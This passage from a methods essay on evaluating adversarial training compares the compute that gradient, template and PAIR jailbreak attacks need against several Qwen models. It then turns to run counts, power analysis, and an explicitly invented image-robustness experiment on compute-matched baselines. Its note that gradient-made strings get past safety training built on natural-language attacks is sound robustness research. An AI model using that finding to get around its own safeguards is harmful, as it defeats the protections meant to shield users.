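| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Against the larger Qwen2.5 model, the gradient attack needs about 18 times as much compute as the template attack to reach 50 per cent success. Allowing ten attempts of each attack does not account for this difference.

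The results for the two Qwen3 models show why one attack at one budget is not enough. Under PAIR, SafeRL is less robust than the other model at small budgets but more robust at larger ones. Under the gradient attack, it is less robust at every budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to SafeRL's safety training, which used attacks in natural language, while the gradient attack produces strings that no person would write. A test that used only attacks like those in training would have missed this weakness.

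The comparison between model sizes needs more care. Under the gradient attack, $C_{50}$ is 20 times as high for the larger Qwen2.5 model as for the smaller one, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from the extra compute per attempt, and the attacker needs only about a third more attempts. This problem does not arise when all the arms train the same network.

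The study also tested how well attacks transfer between models. Gradient attacks made on the smallest model succeeded 99 per cent of the time on that model and 15 per cent of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Some of that drop may be because the Qwen3 model is harder to attack, since even direct gradient attacks succeeded only 36 per cent of the time on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Still, testing the larger model only with transferred attacks could easily overstate its robustness. The study is itself limited because none of its attacks adapts to a particular defence.

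### How many runs

Two runs of the same arm give different results, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the 5 per cent level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark, the true difference $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per arm:

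$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2\approx 15.7\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2 .$$

This assumes that the researcher knows $\sigma$. In practice they have to estimate it from the same few runs, and a t-test allows for this by setting a stricter threshold. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) describes the exact calculation, which uses a noncentral t distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the two calculations give the following numbers.

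| Difference to detect | Runs per arm, simple formula | Runs per arm, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 17 |
| 0.25 points | 63 | 64 |

The correction matters most for small experiments. With four runs per arm, it lowers the estimated chance of detecting a 1-point difference from 80 per cent to about 65.

Noisier experiments need far more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, uses a standard deviation of 5 points, so detecting a 2-point gain takes 99 runs per arm. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), the typical standard deviation is 1.5 points, so detecting the same gain takes nine runs per arm.

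Too few runs can produce false differences as well as hide real ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) splits ten runs of a single method into two groups of five and finds a "significant" difference between them (p = 0.0016). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, also got a significant result when they compared an algorithm with itself. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) shows the opposite error. In one environment, five runs per method did not distinguish the new method from its baselines, but fifteen did. A simulation estimated that the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in that environment was 33 per cent with five runs and 84 per cent with fifteen.

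The standard deviation usually comes from a small pilot, which tends to make the experiment too small. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, studied this with 1,000 published runs of one small CIFAR-10 network. The standard deviation was 1.36 points, but a few runs did much worse than the rest, the worst by about 8 points, and small pilots usually missed them. Two-thirds of pilots with five runs per method led to an experiment that was too small. Using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance, instead of the estimate itself, mostly fixed this. Colas and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is better when feasible.

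For the shadow experiment, suppose a pilot with five runs of each of two arms gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The 80 per cent upper bound on the standard deviation is then about 0.66. To detect a difference of 1 point, the researcher needs seven runs per arm by the simple formula and eight with the t-test, not counting the pilot runs.

Arms can also share seeds, so that the first run of each arm has the same starting weights and the same order of images. The analysis then uses the difference within each pair, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if seeds that do well in one arm tend to do well in another, which a pilot can check. With only five pairs, an exact sign-flip test can't reach the 5 per cent level, even if the new method wins all five times. The test flips the signs of the five differences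 in all 32 possible ways, so its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

### The decision rule and an invented result

The researcher attributes the gain to the adversary if the adaptive arm beats both the random-copies arm and the worst-of-21 arm, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for each difference is entirely above zero. Requiring both makes a false claim less likely but a real effect somewhat easier to miss.

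A second rule covers claims that two arms are equally good. Knopov and Shvai fix a margin in advance, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice (1 point for shadows), and declare two methods equivalent if the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside it. The absence of a significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough experiment will find no significant difference between almost any two methods. Establishing equivalence takes about as many runs as detecting a difference the size of the margin. In one of Knopov and Shvai's earlier comparisons, with two runs per method, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3 per cent even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would have taken 12 runs per method.

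The figures in the next table are invented. Each is an average accuracy over eight runs, and the runs in each arm have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between any two arms therefore has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.54 points and a 90 per cent interval of about ±0.44 points.

| Arm (invented results) | Under shadow attacks (%) | Under unseen alterations (%) |
|---|---|---|
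| Plain | 41.0 | 52.0 |
| Random-copies | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| Worst of 21 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| Frozen-adversary | 66.9 | 58.8 |
| Adaptive | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Random copies with penalty | 68.6 | 60.4 |

In an experiment with only the plain and adaptive arms, adversarial training would appear to add 28 points. But training on random copies with the same compute adds 21 points, three-quarters of that gain, without any adversary.

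The adaptive arm beats the random-copies arm by 7.0 points and the worst-of-21 arm by 2.5, so under the rule the adversary gets credit. The 7.0-point gap is the benefit of using the same compute to search for one hard copy per image instead of learning from eight random ones. The 2.5-point gap shows how much gradients improve on random search, since the adaptive and worst-of-21 arms both pick their copies using the current model and learn from one copy per image.

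The adaptive arm leads the frozen arm by 2.1 points. The two arms have almost the same search, compute and number of copies, so the gap measures the value of responding to the current model. The frozen arm leads worst-of-21 by 0.4 points, and the whole 90 per cent interval is inside the margin, so those two arms are equivalent. A stronger search may still help, because the frozen arm, unlike worst-of-21, doesn't respond to the current model, and that may cancel the benefit.

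Random copies with a penalty score within 0.4 points of the adaptive arm, which again counts as equivalent. The causal claim therefore still holds, but the practical claim does not, because a method without an adversary does as well with the same compute.

On unseen alterations, the adaptive arm beats random copies by 0.7 points. The interval runs from 0.16 to 1.24, which excludes zero, so the gain is real, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it is large enough to matter. Nearly all the improvement over plain training on this test came from the random copies.

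### More than one budget

The ranking of methods can depend on the budget chosen for the comparison. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) compares methods at equal budgets, and the new method has the lowest average score at 0.8 times its usual budget but the highest from 1.0 upwards. The method uses part of its budget to prepare and check training material, so a small budget leaves too little for training. Adversarial training could behave the same way, because most of its compute goes into the adversary's search.

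Suppose the researcher repeats the two main arms at half and double the budget, with these invented accuracies under shadow attacks.

| Budget | Random-copies (%) | Adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 60.8 | 64.1 |
| Full | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Double | 62.3 | 70.4 |

The random-copies arm has almost stopped improving, and even at double the budget it is less accurate than the adaptive arm at half the budget. The adversary therefore saves more than three-quarters of the compute at that level of accuracy, which is visible only by comparing rows. If the random arm had reached 68 per cent at double the budget, the right conclusion would have been that the adversary mainly speeds up learning. Running all three budgets takes three and a half times the compute of the full budget alone, so it makes sense to run the extra budgets only for the arms needed to test the claim.

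### Objections to matching compute

A compute-matched baseline may be unable to use its extra compute, either because random copies stop helping after a while or because longer training makes the model overfit. Early stopping takes care of the overfitting. If the random arm levels off, that rules out more random copies as the explanation for the adversary's gain, but it doesn't rule out other uses of compute. In the shadow experiment, a consistency penalty added 6.6 points with the same compute, whereas doubling the number of random copies per run would have added only 0.3. A claim that extra compute can't explain a gain therefore needs baselines that use the compute in more than one way.

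Testing whether a gain comes from the adaptive adversary or from more augmentation requires a baseline trained on eight random copies of every image, just as a drug trial needs a placebo that no doctor would prescribe. Practitioners may object that nobody would train this way, but that matters only for claims about practical use.

Compute is harder to account for when many models share an adversary, as with GPT-Red, or a published augmentation policy. If the shared part takes $F$ units of compute once, and each of $n$ models then takes $c$ units to train, the compute per model is $c+F/n$. Suppose the shadow researcher stores the frozen adversary's copies and uses them to train eight different models. Training the three source networks and making the copies takes 2,900 units, and each model then needs only 300 more. The total is about 660 units per model, compared with 2,300 for the adaptive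 arm, which has to generate new attacks for every model. A deficit of 2.1 points may be acceptable for less than a third of the compute. A fair comparison reports $F$ and $c$ separately, so that readers can put in their own $n$.

A paper that attributes its gain to how hard the adversarial examples are, or to how they adapt to the model, needs a compute-matched baseline, because that explanation can be false even when the method as a whole works. The most serious objection is that compute is part of the method. Adversarial training searches for bad inputs, and a search takes compute, so a version without the extra compute isn't adversarial training at all. This is a good reason to compare the whole method with plain training, and "PGD training adds 28 points with about eight times the compute" would be a true and useful summary of the invented results. But that comparison doesn't show how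 much of the gain comes from the adversary.
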